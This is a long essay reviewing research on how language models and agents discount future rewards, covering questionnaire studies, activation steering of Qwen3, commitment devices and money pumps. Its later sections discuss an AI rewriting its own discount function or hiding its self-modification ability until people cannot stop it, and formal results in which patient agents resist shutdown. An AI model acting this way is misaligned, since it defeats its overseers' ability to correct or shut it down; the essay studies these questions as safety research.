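The language models answered Kirby's standard 27-item questionnaire, which offers choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The answers are used to estimate k, the discount rate in the hyperbolic formula, with time measured in days. The models' values were below 0.005, between an eighth and a third of the human controls' value of about 0.013. A payment of $100 in 30 days is worth $72 now at the human rate and $87 at a rate of 0.005.

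These models were more patient than the human controls on this questionnaire. The result isn't evidence that they discount hyperbolically, because the questionnaire assumes a hyperbolic curve to calculate k. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the form of discounting in language models as an open question.

Written reasoning made the four-billion-parameter model less patient and the eight-billion-parameter model more patient. The researchers describe the smaller model's drop in patience as stronger present bias, but this questionnaire cannot distinguish present bias from steady impatience, because the smaller payment is always immediate.

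The researchers also tested whether models take deadlines into account. Each of 960 prompts offered a choice between an investment that paid $20,000 in six months and one that paid $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. When a prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so they counted that choice as coherent.

Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year investment 47% to 53% of the time, even though the investment could not pay out before the deadline. Its answers depended heavily on the order of the options, although the near-even split looks like random guessing. Reward size and label format made almost no difference. Without a deadline, the model's preference stayed stable when the options were swapped.

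The researchers gave the same test to 29 other models. Only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 made coherent choices 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so using a simple two-way rule that stopped working at longer horizons.

This shows which models are worth testing for preference reversals, although it did not test for them itself. If a model does not use the dates in a prompt properly, its answers to near and far questions may differ for reasons unrelated to discounting.

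### Making a model more patient

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to change Qwen3-4B's time preference by altering its internal activity. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from that activity whether the model favoured a short-term or long-term answer. They then turned the probe into a steering vector, a list of numbers they added to the activity while the model ran.

Applying the vector at layer 22 with a strength of 50 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. A negative strength pushed the model towards short-term answers. In open-ended writing, the model moved between dealing with urgent problems and discussing long-term strategy. At a strength of 60 in either direction, its writing got worse.

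The probe for the preference was most accurate at layer 26, at 99.2%, but steering had only a weak effect there. A probe for an unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, was also more than 95% accurate across many of the same layers, so these layers do not encode only information about time. The researchers call their evidence for steering suggestive.

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) extends this kind of steering to financial advice. Its prompts come from a user who can take one sum now or a larger sum later. Each steering condition uses 768 prompts, which combine eight ratios between the sums, twelve delays and eight scales. The scales multiply both sums by the same number to show whether the model responds to the ratio or to particular dollar amounts.

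Even successful steering might not prevent reversals. Lowering k makes a model more patient, but its discount curve is still hyperbolic. To make the model's preferences consistent over time, steering would have to change the curve's shape as well as its steepness.

### When longer delays needed less compensation

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used a design with separate dates for the sooner and later payments. They fitted the choices with

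P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d × d + b_p × r),

where d is the gap between the payments, r is the extra money for waiting as a share of the sooner payment, and σ turns the total into a probability.

This formula omits the date of the sooner payment, so it gives the same prediction for two questions with the same gap and premium, even if the sooner payment comes today in one and in a year in the other. If the model's preference reversed between them, this analysis would average the two answers and hide the reversal.

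In the same experiment, Qwen3-4B needed less compensation for longer waits when written reasoning was turned on. A model like this might refuse to wait a week for an extra 10% but agree to wait a month for it. No discount function that falls with delay can explain this. Qwen3-8B required larger premiums for longer waits, but it discounted only weakly over short periods. Present bias would instead produce steep discounting when a short wait meant giving up an immediate reward.

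In this study, written reasoning generally made models' choices more coherent. For example, reasoning models did better on tests of whether their preferences were complete and transitive. But Qwen3-4B's result shows that a model can do well on such tests and still value time strangely.

### Decisions over several steps

Some experiments infer time preferences from a series of decisions. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, uses a standard economic model of job search. An unemployed worker receives one wage offer each period and can either accept it and keep the job, or reject it and wait for another.

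Patient workers hold out for higher wages. If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and there is no unemployment benefit, the lowest acceptable wage w satisfies

w = γ/(1 − γ) × (100 − w)²/200.

A worker with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 accepts offers above about 63, while one with a discount factor of 0.5 accepts offers above about 27. Researchers can therefore infer the discount factor that would explain the offers a language model accepts.

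Cook and colleagues estimated discount factors this way, but the models' answers were harder to explain with a consistent set of preferences than their answers in simpler games about dividing money. For instance, if a model accepts an offer of 50 but rejects an offer of 60 in the same circumstances, no discount factor can explain both choices.

As in the 16-or-30 choice, researchers cannot tell a reversal from steady impatience by looking only at the final decision. They would also have to ask the model in advance which offers it plans to accept.

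Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat immediately or wait for a better reward. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Every simulated minute, for about 20 minutes, an agent could either wait or eat the marshmallow, which earned a reward of 1 and ended its run. Agents that waited until the end received 2.

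In 19,200 runs, 75.9% of agents waited until the end. Another 12.5% ate at the first opportunity, and the remaining 11.6% waited at first but ate later. These late eaters come closest in these experiments to abandoning a plan, but hyperbolic discounting does not explain their behaviour. The smaller reward was always available immediately, while the larger one got closer every minute. An agent that initially preferred to wait should have found waiting more attractive with each minute, whether it discounted exponentially or hyperbolically.

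Occasional lapses are a simpler explanation. If every agent that waited at first had about a 0.7% chance of eating in each later minute, roughly as many would have eaten before the end as actually did.

The researchers also varied whether agents could see what others did and whether they had to question themselves before answering. The table shows the average results.

| Condition | Waited until the end |
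|---|---|
| Agent saw only its own history | 76.3% |
| Agent saw other agents' choices | 75.4% |
| Self-questioning was optional | 77.6% |
| Self-questioning was compulsory | 74.1% |

The assigned persona mattered far more. An agent told it was a child had about 66 times the odds of eating in a given minute as one told it was an adult. An agent with a neutral attitude to sweets had 3% of the odds of one that craved them. When the researchers removed both age and cravings from the prompt, almost every agent waited until the end.

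### Discounting or limited planning?

An agent may choose an immediate reward because it gives the future little weight or because it does not think ahead. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) include both explanations in one model of behaviour. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games lasting one to five rounds. Players contributed to a public good in the first game, contributed to reduce the risk of a shared loss in the second, and used a resource that could run out in the third.

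In the model, an agent considers only the immediate benefit with probability ω. Otherwise, it plans ahead and discounts later rounds exponentially, by a factor of δ per round. An agent with δ = 0.5 and ω = 0 always gives the next round half weight, while an agent with δ = 1 and ω = 0.5 ignores the future in half of its decisions and gives it full weight in the other half. The model also allows for random errors and a tendency to repeat the previous action.

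The researchers collected choices in 500 scenarios for each game, with and without instructions about what the agent should value. Their full model predicted new choices better than models that assumed optimal planning. They report these predictions and the agents' social preferences, but no separate estimates of δ and ω. They caution that their method does not uniquely separate what an agent values from how it makes decisions.

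This uncertainty matters for reversal tests because limited planning can look like present bias. Suppose an agent thinks only one step ahead in 60% of its decisions, and in the other 40% plans fully and prefers the $120 in the table at the start of this section. In the near question, it takes the $100 today whenever it thinks one step ahead, so it waits for the $120 only 40% of the time. In the far question, both payments are too far away for one-step thinking to consider. If the agent chooses at random in those cases, it picks the $120 in half of them, which brings the total to 40% + 30% = 70%.

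The majority now prefers the other option, in the same proportions as the thirsty people in the juice experiment in the first section. The agent doesn't discount at all when it plans properly. A researcher could check whether limited planning causes the reversal by asking the model to work out the consequences of each option before it chooses. If so, the reversal should shrink or disappear.

### More patient than people, or less?

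Some earlier studies found that language models were less patient than people. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of survey respondents. GPT-3.5 prioritized getting the money sooner over everything else. GPT-4 would wait for a large enough reward but still discounted more steeply than people. Asking the models to explain their decisions reduced but did not eliminate the difference from humans.

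Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the opposite, but they used newer models and a different questionnaire, and either change could explain the difference. The choice of model matters even within a family, since the two sizes of Qwen3 responded to delay in opposite ways. Written reasoning also matters, and it moved those two sizes in opposite directions.

Prompts can also change how patient a model appears. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) compared models with a human sample and measured how far each model's choices shifted between present-oriented and future-oriented prompts. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards under future-oriented prompts. Models that reasoned correctly about time also tended to be future-oriented when deciding as an AI. A study that prompts a model to answer like a typical person may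 therefore measure less patience than one that prompts it for its own choice.

These results suggest that language models are not consistently more or less patient than people. Researchers could measure how much each factor contributes by giving older and newer models the same questionnaire and prompts, with reasoning both on and off.

### Other explanations for the answers

Models may be imitating the people who wrote their training text. The marshmallow experiment supports this, since an agent's patience depended strongly on whether its prompt described a child or an adult. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more similar as the models get larger, and they suspect that shared training data is the cause. But imitating typical human answers doesn't explain why some models are several times more patient than people, or why Qwen3-4B needed less compensation for longer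 waits. Cook and colleagues found that personas had a limited effect in their money-sharing games, so the strength of imitation seems to depend on the task.

The experiments may also be in a model's training data. The marshmallow test is famous, and Manakina and colleagues kept the marshmallow in their prompts. Mazyaki and colleagues included at least one question with both rewards in the future, as a reversal test requires, but one model's explanation for switching options in their experiment mentioned hyperbolic discounting. A model trained on the textbook result might reproduce the reversal because people show it, or avoid it because textbooks treat it as a mistake. Researchers could reduce this problem by disguising the choice, for example as a decision about when to run two maintenance jobs.

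Knowledge of finance could have a different effect, because a model that simply compared each offer with a market interest rate would discount exponentially and very little. The questionnaire results don't fit that pattern well. The models were patient by human standards, but if their k values were between a third and an eighth of the human value, they would still require simple interest of roughly 60% to 160% a year. Those rates are far above market rates.

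Option order can distort the results even when researchers present both orders. Mazeika and colleagues combined the answers from both orders, which cancels a steady bias towards one position. But a model that always picks the first option then chooses each payment half the time, so it appears indifferent. Reporting the two orders separately would distinguish position bias from indifference, as it did for Qwen3-4B in the deadline test.

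Finally, a model never receives the money, so the payment date doesn't affect when it can spend it, as it would for a person. The question may be closer to a request for advice, and in the second steering study the models were in fact asked for advice. Abels and colleagues found that even within simulated tasks, answers to one-off questions can be a poor guide to behaviour. In questionnaires, all three models gave about equal weight to their own and another player's earnings, but in games without instructions about what to value, they gave almost no weight to the other player's earnings. The difference persisted in final rounds, when there were no later rounds to plan for.

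That comparison concerned generosity, so it does not show that time preferences change in the same way. It does suggest testing time preferences with choices that affect the agent's own work. For example, an agent with a limited number of searches could use them now for a quick partial answer or save them for a better answer later. Researchers could ask for its plan several steps in advance, then see what it does when it has to choose.

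## How can an agent bind its future choices?

An agent that foresees that its preferences will reverse can respond in two ways, according to Strotz. It can restrict its later options, which he called precommitment. Or it can choose the best plan among those it would actually follow, which he called consistent planning.

In the 16-or-30 choice, an agent that discounts by 1/(1+t) wants on Monday to wait for the 30 but will take the 16 on Tuesday. With consistent planning, it gets only the 16. Precommitment can get it the 30, either by removing the option to take the 16 or by attaching a fine to it. On Tuesday the agent values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15, so any fine above 1, payable that day, makes it wait, and it never pays the fine. A fine of 0.50 is worse than no fine, because the agent still takes the 16 and has to pay the fine.

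### Outside constraints

Strotz saw precommitment in insurance policies and in his own choice to be paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought people who bind themselves should expect to regret it at times, because a restriction they never regretted would have no purpose. He also noticed that people prefer restrictions that start later. The US Army, for example, offered volunteers a furlough that began the day they enlisted.

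He then asked why people don't bind themselves more often, and answered that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities makes it valuable to keep options open. Suppose the agent might face an emergency on Tuesday in which having the 16 that day would be worth 40 to it. Removing the option is worth 10 on Monday whatever happens. Keeping it is worth 8 normally and 20 in an emergency, so removal is better only if the chance of an emergency is below one in six. A fine of 2 does better than removal because the agent waits on an ordinary day, but in an emergency it pays the fine and takes the money.

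The social theorist Jon Elster made Odysseus the standard example of an outside constraint. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this use of force from milder arrangements that only change incentives, such as a pension scheme with a withdrawal penalty or, for someone who hates breaking promises, a promise to a friend.

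The main difficulty with outside constraints is obtaining one. Andreou points out in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that a suitable device may be hard to identify or unavailable, and that a procrastinator may also put off looking for it. Someone who never sets one up may therefore still care about the goal as much as they claim to. Another difficulty is deciding which of a person's conflicting wishes has authority. When Odysseus begs for release, his crew has to choose between that wish and his earlier wish to stay bound. Strotz raised the same problem about a person who tries to revoke an irrevocable trust, and said he could not settle it.

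### Personal rules and resolute choice

Ainslie argues that people can also bind themselves without outside help, by adopting personal rules. Someone with a rule treats today's choice as a precedent for a series of similar choices. Suppose the agent faces the 16-or-30 choice today and will face it again in seven days. The table shows the values today.

| | Today's choice | Next week's choice | Total |
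|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 16 both times | 16 | 16 × 1/8 = 2 | 18 |
| Wait both times | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | 30 × 1/9 = 3.33 | 18.33 |
| Take the 16 today, wait next week | 16 | 3.33 | 19.33 |

If the agent considers only today's choice, it prefers 16 now to 30 later. If it expects to choose the same way next week, it prefers to wait both times, because next week's choice is still far enough away for the larger sum to look more attractive.

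The last row of the table shows the weakness of such rules. By its preferences today, the agent would do best to make one exception now and keep the rule from next week. It will keep the rule today only if it believes that a lapse now makes a lapse next week likely. Andreou describes saving for retirement as a prisoner's dilemma with the same structure. Each of a person's successive selves would rather they all saved than none did, but would most like only the others to save.

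The philosophers McClennen and Bratman think a rational agent can often keep a plan without a constraint or a rule of this kind. McClennen thinks so because agents who deliberate by sticking to good plans do better. Bratman thinks so because the agent would later regret changing the plan, as the woman who keeps spending her pension contributions will when she retires.

The two tests give different answers in Kavka's toxin puzzle. By McClennen's test, the person should drink the toxin, but Bratman's test gives them no reason to, because no one who already has the money would regret not drinking it.

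The main objection to McClennen is the one Strotz made in the 1950s, that an agent has no reason to follow a plan now just because it was once the best one. Bratman's test does give the agent a stake in the future, but he accepts that regret is sometimes misguided. He has since moved away from the idea that an agent should act against its preferences, and suggests that it may come under rational pressure to change them. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans matter so much. In their example, a person surfs the web instead of writing an important memo. One more second of surfing never makes the difference, but the person has to stop at some point. They argue that stopping in good time is enough, whether or not the person chose the moment in advance.

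If resolute choice is rational, outside constraints may be needlessly indirect. Andreou suggests that agents might then need them only to make up for irrational lapses. A programmer can build a resolute agent without settling whether resolute choice is rational. In the shop-stocking and Atari experiments in the third section, for example, the learning algorithm keeps applying the weights from the start of the episode.

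### Commitment devices in field experiments

The best evidence on whether people want to bind themselves, and what happens when they do, comes from savings accounts and gyms. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to survey 1,777 current and former clients. They then offered 710 of them an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was its only attraction. A second group got a visit encouraging them to save in ordinary accounts, and a third got nothing.

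Of the clients offered the locked account, 202 (28.4%) opened one. After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients assigned to the offer than in the group that got nothing. This was 81% of what they had held at the start, but it was significant only at the 10% level. Compared with the group that got only encouragement, the average gain was 288 pesos, which chance could easily explain. The result was clearer for the share of clients who increased their savings, a measure less sensitive to a few large savers. That share was 5.6 percentage points higher among clients assigned to the offer than among those who got only encouragement.

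The survey had also asked people to choose between a payment now and one in a month, and between a payment in six months and one in seven. Women who were impatient in the first choice but patient in the second were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account. Among men the difference was small and not significant. The result for women was again significant only at the 10% level, but it links preference reversals in a questionnaire to a real decision, as the theory of the sophisticated agent predicts.

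Most of the accounts had little effect, however. Half received no deposit after the first, and of the 62 people who had locked their savings until the balance reached a certain amount, only six met that target within a year.

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested a stricter account in the same country. All 913 participants, most of whom had low incomes, made a savings plan and received a free ordinary account. Half could then sign up for fixed weekly or fortnightly instalments and choose a penalty that they would pay to charity if they missed too many. Another quarter could open a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues tested.

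The instalment account raised average savings by 429 pesos by the goal date, compared with 148 pesos for the locked account. But 55% of the people who signed up for instalments defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came right after the account was opened, whereas defaults caused by bad luck would probably be spread over the whole period. John thinks many clients chose a penalty too small to change their behaviour.

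The 16-or-30 choice shows how such a mistake can happen. Take the quasi-hyperbolic agent from the first section, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95. On Tuesday it values the 30 at 14.25, so only a fine above 1.75 would make it wait. If it believes its β is 0.55, it expects to value the 30 at about 15.7 and thinks a fine of 1 is enough. It signs up, takes the 16 and pays the fine. An agent unaware of its bias would not have signed up, and one with an accurate forecast would have set a larger fine or declined to sign up. John's data fit this pattern. Among equally inconsistent people, those who were more aware of their inconsistency were less likely to open the instalment account. When they did open one, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

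Low completion rates are common. The table gives figures from John's experiment and the review of earlier studies that accompanies it.

| Commitment | Uptake | Share of takers who kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Lock savings until they reach a set amount | 28% (including date locks) | 10% |
| Save in instalments or pay a penalty | 27% | 45% |
| Pass a nicotine test or lose savings | 11% | 34% |
| Never go 14 days without visiting the gym, or lose a stake | 12% | 63% |
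| Bet on losing weight | takers only | 20% |

A commitment contract can help even if most people who sign it miss their target. Two-thirds of those who signed the smoking contract failed the test, but offering it still raised the share of people who quit by 3 percentage points.

Deadlines are a less demanding device. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002), 68% of the students set themselves binding deadlines for essays, according to John's review. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that self-set deadlines improved people's work, but that people did not set the deadlines where they would have helped most.

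*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) gives the strongest reason to doubt that choosing a commitment shows self-knowledge. In its experiment, 1,248 gym members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more, so it is attractive only as a commitment. When the target was 8 visits, 64% of members chose the second option, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16. Random assignment to the 12-visit contract raised attendance by about 3.5 visits.

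The researchers also offered $80 on condition that the member visited *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% chose this too, and people who took one kind of contract were more likely to take the other. Few people can have a self-control problem that makes them exercise both too much and too little, so Carrera and colleagues conclude that many were misjudging the value of the contracts. They checked that members had not confused the two offers. Telling members that people at their gym tended to overestimate their attendance made them less willing to take a contract to go more often.

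The researchers estimated an average β of 0.55 and an average believed β of 0.84 from the members' behaviour under other payments. In the resulting model, the contracts left the people who chose them worse off by an average of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 for the three targets, respectively. Some missed the target and lost the $80, and others put off going and then crowded too many visits into the last days. These losses depend on the model's assumptions, but people's choice of contracts to exercise less is direct evidence that they accept commitments by mistake.

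### Charging an agent at both ends of a reversal

An inconsistent agent can also lose money to a trader who understands its preferences. Suppose the agent has the right to 16 on Tuesday. On Monday the trader offers to exchange this for 30 on Wednesday, for a fee of 1. The agent currently values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it accepts, since 10 − 1 is more than 8. On Tuesday the trader offers to reverse the exchange for 0.50. The agent now values the 30 at 15, so it accepts again, since 16 − 0.50 is more than 15. It ends up with the 16 it started with, minus 1.50 in fees.

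Philosophers call this kind of exploitation a money pump. The usual version targets preferences that run in a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a candidate who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate one to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant one to the full one. A dean who charges $20 for each swap can keep the candidate trading round the circle until the money runs out. A reversal over time gives the trader only one round trip per pair of dates, because each date comes only once, but the trader can return the next week with a new pair.

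According to Gustafsson, a money pump is evidence of irrationality only if the agent knows in advance what offers are coming, because anyone can lose to a better-informed trader. The naive agent may know about both offers and still accept both, because it wrongly expects to refuse the second.

A sophisticated agent declines the trade on Monday. It predicts that it will change back on Tuesday, so the trade would cost it 1 and gain it nothing. It keeps the 16 and pays no fees. This protects the agent from the pump above, but not from every trader.

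Suppose instead that the agent starts with the right to 30 on Wednesday, and the trader announces a plan to offer 16 for it on Tuesday, less a fee of 0.50. The agent knows it will accept. On Monday, it values that outcome at 15.50 × 1/2 = 7.75 and keeping the 30 at 10, so if the trader offers to stay away on Tuesday for a payment of 1, the agent pays. It ends up with the 30 it already had and is 1 poorer, although it could have kept the 30 for nothing by refusing on Tuesday. The agent's foresight leads it to buy a commitment device that it needs only because of the trader.

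A resolute agent avoids both losses because it keeps to Monday's plan. In the first case, it pays 1 for Monday's exchange, refuses to change back on Tuesday and collects the 30. In the second, it will turn down Tuesday's offer, so it has no reason to pay the trader to stay away. The economic theory paper *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* similarly concludes that sticking to a plan can make an agent less vulnerable to Dutch books, sets of trades that guarantee a loss. Gustafsson rejects both foresight and resoluteness as defences of circular preferences, but that argument concerns preferences that stay the same. It does not settle whether an agent whose preferences change with time is irrational, though the losses do give such an agent a motive to become consistent.

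### Rewriting the discount function

People can't easily change how they discount, but a program might. Miller and Yampolskiy consider an AI that weights a reward t periods away by 1/(1+t) and is able to edit this formula. They propose that it change the weight to

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of periods since the change.

The new formula freezes the weights the agent used on the day it made the change. If m periods have passed since then, a reward that is now t periods away arrives t + m periods after the change. On the day of the change, the agent gave that date a weight of 1/(1 + (t + m)), and the new formula gives it the same weight now. As time passes, t falls by one each time m rises by one, so the weight on each date stays the same. In Lattimore and Hutter's theorem from the second section, this is the case in which α is always 1.

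The table shows what happens if the agent makes the change on Monday.

| | Weight on Tuesday | Weight on Wednesday | Value of the 16 | Value of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, m = 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 8 | 10 |
| Tuesday, old formula | 1 | 1/2 | 16 | 15 |
| Tuesday, new formula, m = 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 8 | 10 |

The agent now behaves like a resolute one, but it doesn't have to resist anything, because on Tuesday it prefers to wait. Like the resolute Atari agent, it becomes more patient over time. On the day of the change, it weights the next period at 1/2 of the present one, and 99 periods later at 100/101.

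The result depends on when the agent makes the change. If it waited until Tuesday morning, it would freeze weights that favour the 16. Rewriting therefore makes permanent whichever preferences the agent has at the time, without settling whether Monday's or Tuesday's are better.

An argument by Stephen Omohundro suggests that an AI would want to do this. He argued in 2008 that AI systems would tend to preserve their utility functions (the functions that score outcomes by how well they meet the system's goals), because a system with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones. Our agent's formula gives different rankings on different days, so the agent cannot preserve both the formula and Monday's ranking. If it wants its later actions to serve its present goals, as Omohundro's argument assumes, it has to keep Monday's ranking and change the formula.

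Miller and Yampolskiy reach the same conclusion from an exception that Omohundro allowed. He accepted that an agent might change its own goals if this improved how other agents behaved, for instance by making blackmail pointless. A time-inconsistent agent's future selves are, in a sense, other agents whose behaviour it would like to improve. Miller and Yampolskiy add that such an agent cannot be content with its future preferences, because if it preferred them, it would already have them.

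That argument establishes only a weak motive. In the 16-or-30 choice, the rewrite is worth at most 2 to the agent on Monday, so the agent would not make it if doing so meant giving up more than 2. A naive agent has no motive, because it expects to keep its plan anyway. A one-step myopic agent has none either, because it gives no weight to the later choices that the rewrite would protect.

Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why even an agent that sees the benefit of the new formula might not adopt it. The most convincing for present systems is that the agent may be unable to. Developers decide how a model's weights change, and they may have deliberately blocked self-modification. But the formula needs only a clock and a record of the starting date, so an agent that keeps notes could apply a rough version without changing its weights. If it lost the notes, m would go back to zero and the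 old conflict would return.

An agent might also dislike changing itself, or see the change as part of a trade-off it would rather keep. Miller and Yampolskiy compare this to someone who is drawn to very charitable people and dislikes it when they put strangers first, but would not want to stop minding. This is possible, but only if the agent has a further preference of this kind, and nothing about discounting makes that likely.

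A more drastic option is for the agent to reduce its later self's intelligence or corrupt its information. The later self, knowing that it was now a poor judge, might defer to what its earlier self had wanted. This approach fails if the earlier self cannot foresee most of the situations that will come up, and a less intelligent successor may make bad decisions of its own.

The remaining reasons concern timing. An AI might hide its ability to modify itself until people could no longer stop it. It might also be too busy. An AI racing to claim resources in an expanding universe would permanently lose some of them if it spent even a few nanoseconds on the rewrite. In less extreme cases, a short delay is a weak reason for not rewriting, but present bias can make the delay long. Rewriting takes effort now and brings benefits later, so it is the kind of task a present-biased agent puts off, like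 Andreou's procrastinator who never gets round to finding a device.

Miller and Yampolskiy also note that, under relativity, there is no single measure of elapsed time. A copy of the agent that returned from a fast journey would have a smaller m than the original, and the two could disagree about trade-offs. Pausing a copy could have the same effect. If an operator paused one of two identical copies for a month, and each counted only the time it had been running, they would then weigh the same trade-offs differently.

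### Commitment devices for artificial agents

Research on artificial agents has mostly looked at restrictions that someone else imposes. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) studies a model by Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren in which an agent moves through a network of tasks towards a reward. At each point the agent counts the effort of the next task in full and multiplies everything later by β. It gives up if the effort looks larger than the reward. An outside party, the principal, can help by removing tasks or adding shortcuts.

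Removing an option can help an agent even if the agent would have chosen it. Suppose that β is 0.5 and the reward is worth 22 units of effort, which the agent values at 11 until it arrives. One route has a task that takes 2 units of effort and then one that takes 16, and another has two tasks that take 7 each.

| Route | Apparent cost at the start | Apparent cost halfway | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
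| 2, then 16 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 16 | Gives up halfway |
| 7, then 7 | 7 + 3.5 = 10.5 | 7 | Finishes |

Suppose an agent can take either of two routes to a reward. It picks the first because that route seems to take less effort, and then quits before reaching the reward. If the principal removes that route, the agent takes the second and collects the reward. A sophisticated agent, which foresees that it would quit, could ask the principal to remove the first route. The removal would then be a commitment device in Strotz's sense.

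*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes commitment devices for AI agents, mainly so that they can make credible agreements with one another. Some of the problems it raises also apply to an agent that binds only itself. It is unclear how reliably agents built on language models would respond to a threatened penalty. And if a device modifies an agent's weights to make it take a certain action, the user can still prevent that action by shutting the agent down.

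There do not yet seem to be any experiments in which a learning agent or a language model could bind its own later choices. A researcher could adapt the gym study by giving a model a fixed number of searches for a long task and letting it lock some of them away until the final stage, for a small penalty. The researcher would then compare the results with runs that had no lock available to see whether the lock helped. The researcher should also offer the model the opposite lock, which forces it to use its searches early. Advice about self-control is common in training text, so a model that accepted both locks despite the penalty would probably be responding to the idea of commitment, not to a forecast of what it would otherwise do.

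## Does inconsistency make an agent easier to correct or shut down?

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by the people who are supposed to control it. An agent that can bind its later choices might commit itself to resisting those people. An agent that abandons its plans would abandon plans to resist, but also plans to cooperate. Inconsistency could therefore make an agent more or less corrigible, depending on what it has planned and when the drawbacks of the plan would occur.

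Most formal work on corrigibility deals with shutdown. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, have the agent make two decisions. The first can affect whether a human asks it to shut down, and the second is whether to obey. An agent with time-inconsistent preferences may evaluate the same shutdown differently when it makes each decision.

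### Why patient agents resist more

Thornley proves three theorems about when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button. The first covers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers to stay on, and reliably try to cause it if it prefers to shut down. For example, suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 0, and the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Trying to prevent a press then has an expected value of 9, compared with 5 for leaving the button alone and 1 for trying to cause a press.

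One condition of the theorem is that the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and plans around that prediction, as a sophisticated agent does. A naive agent can break this condition because it is wrong about its later choices, but that error gives it no reason to leave the button alone.

This result would not apply to an agent that had no preference about the button, but the second theorem suggests such an agent would be hard to make useful. Suppose an agent discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer, whether it runs for a short or long time. If it can find from 0 to 5 facts in either case, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Thornley shows that if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference between the two runs in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want the button pressed or not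 pressed.

Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time, energy or computing power, which might deter an agent. The third theorem shows that this protection weakens as the agent becomes more patient. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, which is a low standard of patience for a useful agent. If it expects to be shut down before it can do anything at step 2, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and get the 101. An agent that discounts exponentially would give up at most γ × 101 facts.

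| Discount factor γ | Most facts the agent would give up at step 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.9 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 101 |

Thornley thinks training impatient agents is a promising idea, but adds that any impatience makes an agent less useful and that even a slightly patient agent will sometimes accept a loss in order to interfere. Developers would have to make sure that interfering meant a larger loss than the agent was willing to accept.

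Another formal result also depends on patience. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider an agent that, in a new situation, can shut down or move to a state that it can keep revisiting. The agent gets the reward for shutdown once, but it gets the other state's reward on every visit. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 to an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and only about 1.1 to an agent with γ = 0.1. Krakovna and Kramar prove that, when γ is high enough, if shutdown is the best choice under some reward function, swapping the rewards of the two states makes shutdown a bad choice.

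None of these results depends on inconsistency. Every agent in the table above discounts exponentially, so each one resists exactly when it planned to.

### What inconsistency adds

Suppose people will ask an agent to shut down at step 1. If it resists, it gets −16 at step 1 and then 30 at step 2 because it can go on working. If it shuts down, it gets 0. The table compares two exponential agents with a naive one that discounts by d(t) = 1/(1+t).

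| Agent | Resisting, seen from step 0 | Resisting, seen from step 1 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | −8 + 7.5 = −0.5 | −16 + 15 = −1 | Plans to comply and does |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | −14.4 + 24.3 = 9.9 | −16 + 27 = 11 | Plans to resist and does |
| Hyperbolic, naive | −8 + 10 = 2 | −16 + 15 = −1 | Plans to resist, then complies |

The agent with γ = 0.5 complies because it is impatient. The naive agent's compliance is less reassuring because it comes from a preference reversal. At step 0 the naive agent wanted to resist, and it failed to prepare only because it wrongly expected to go through with that plan.

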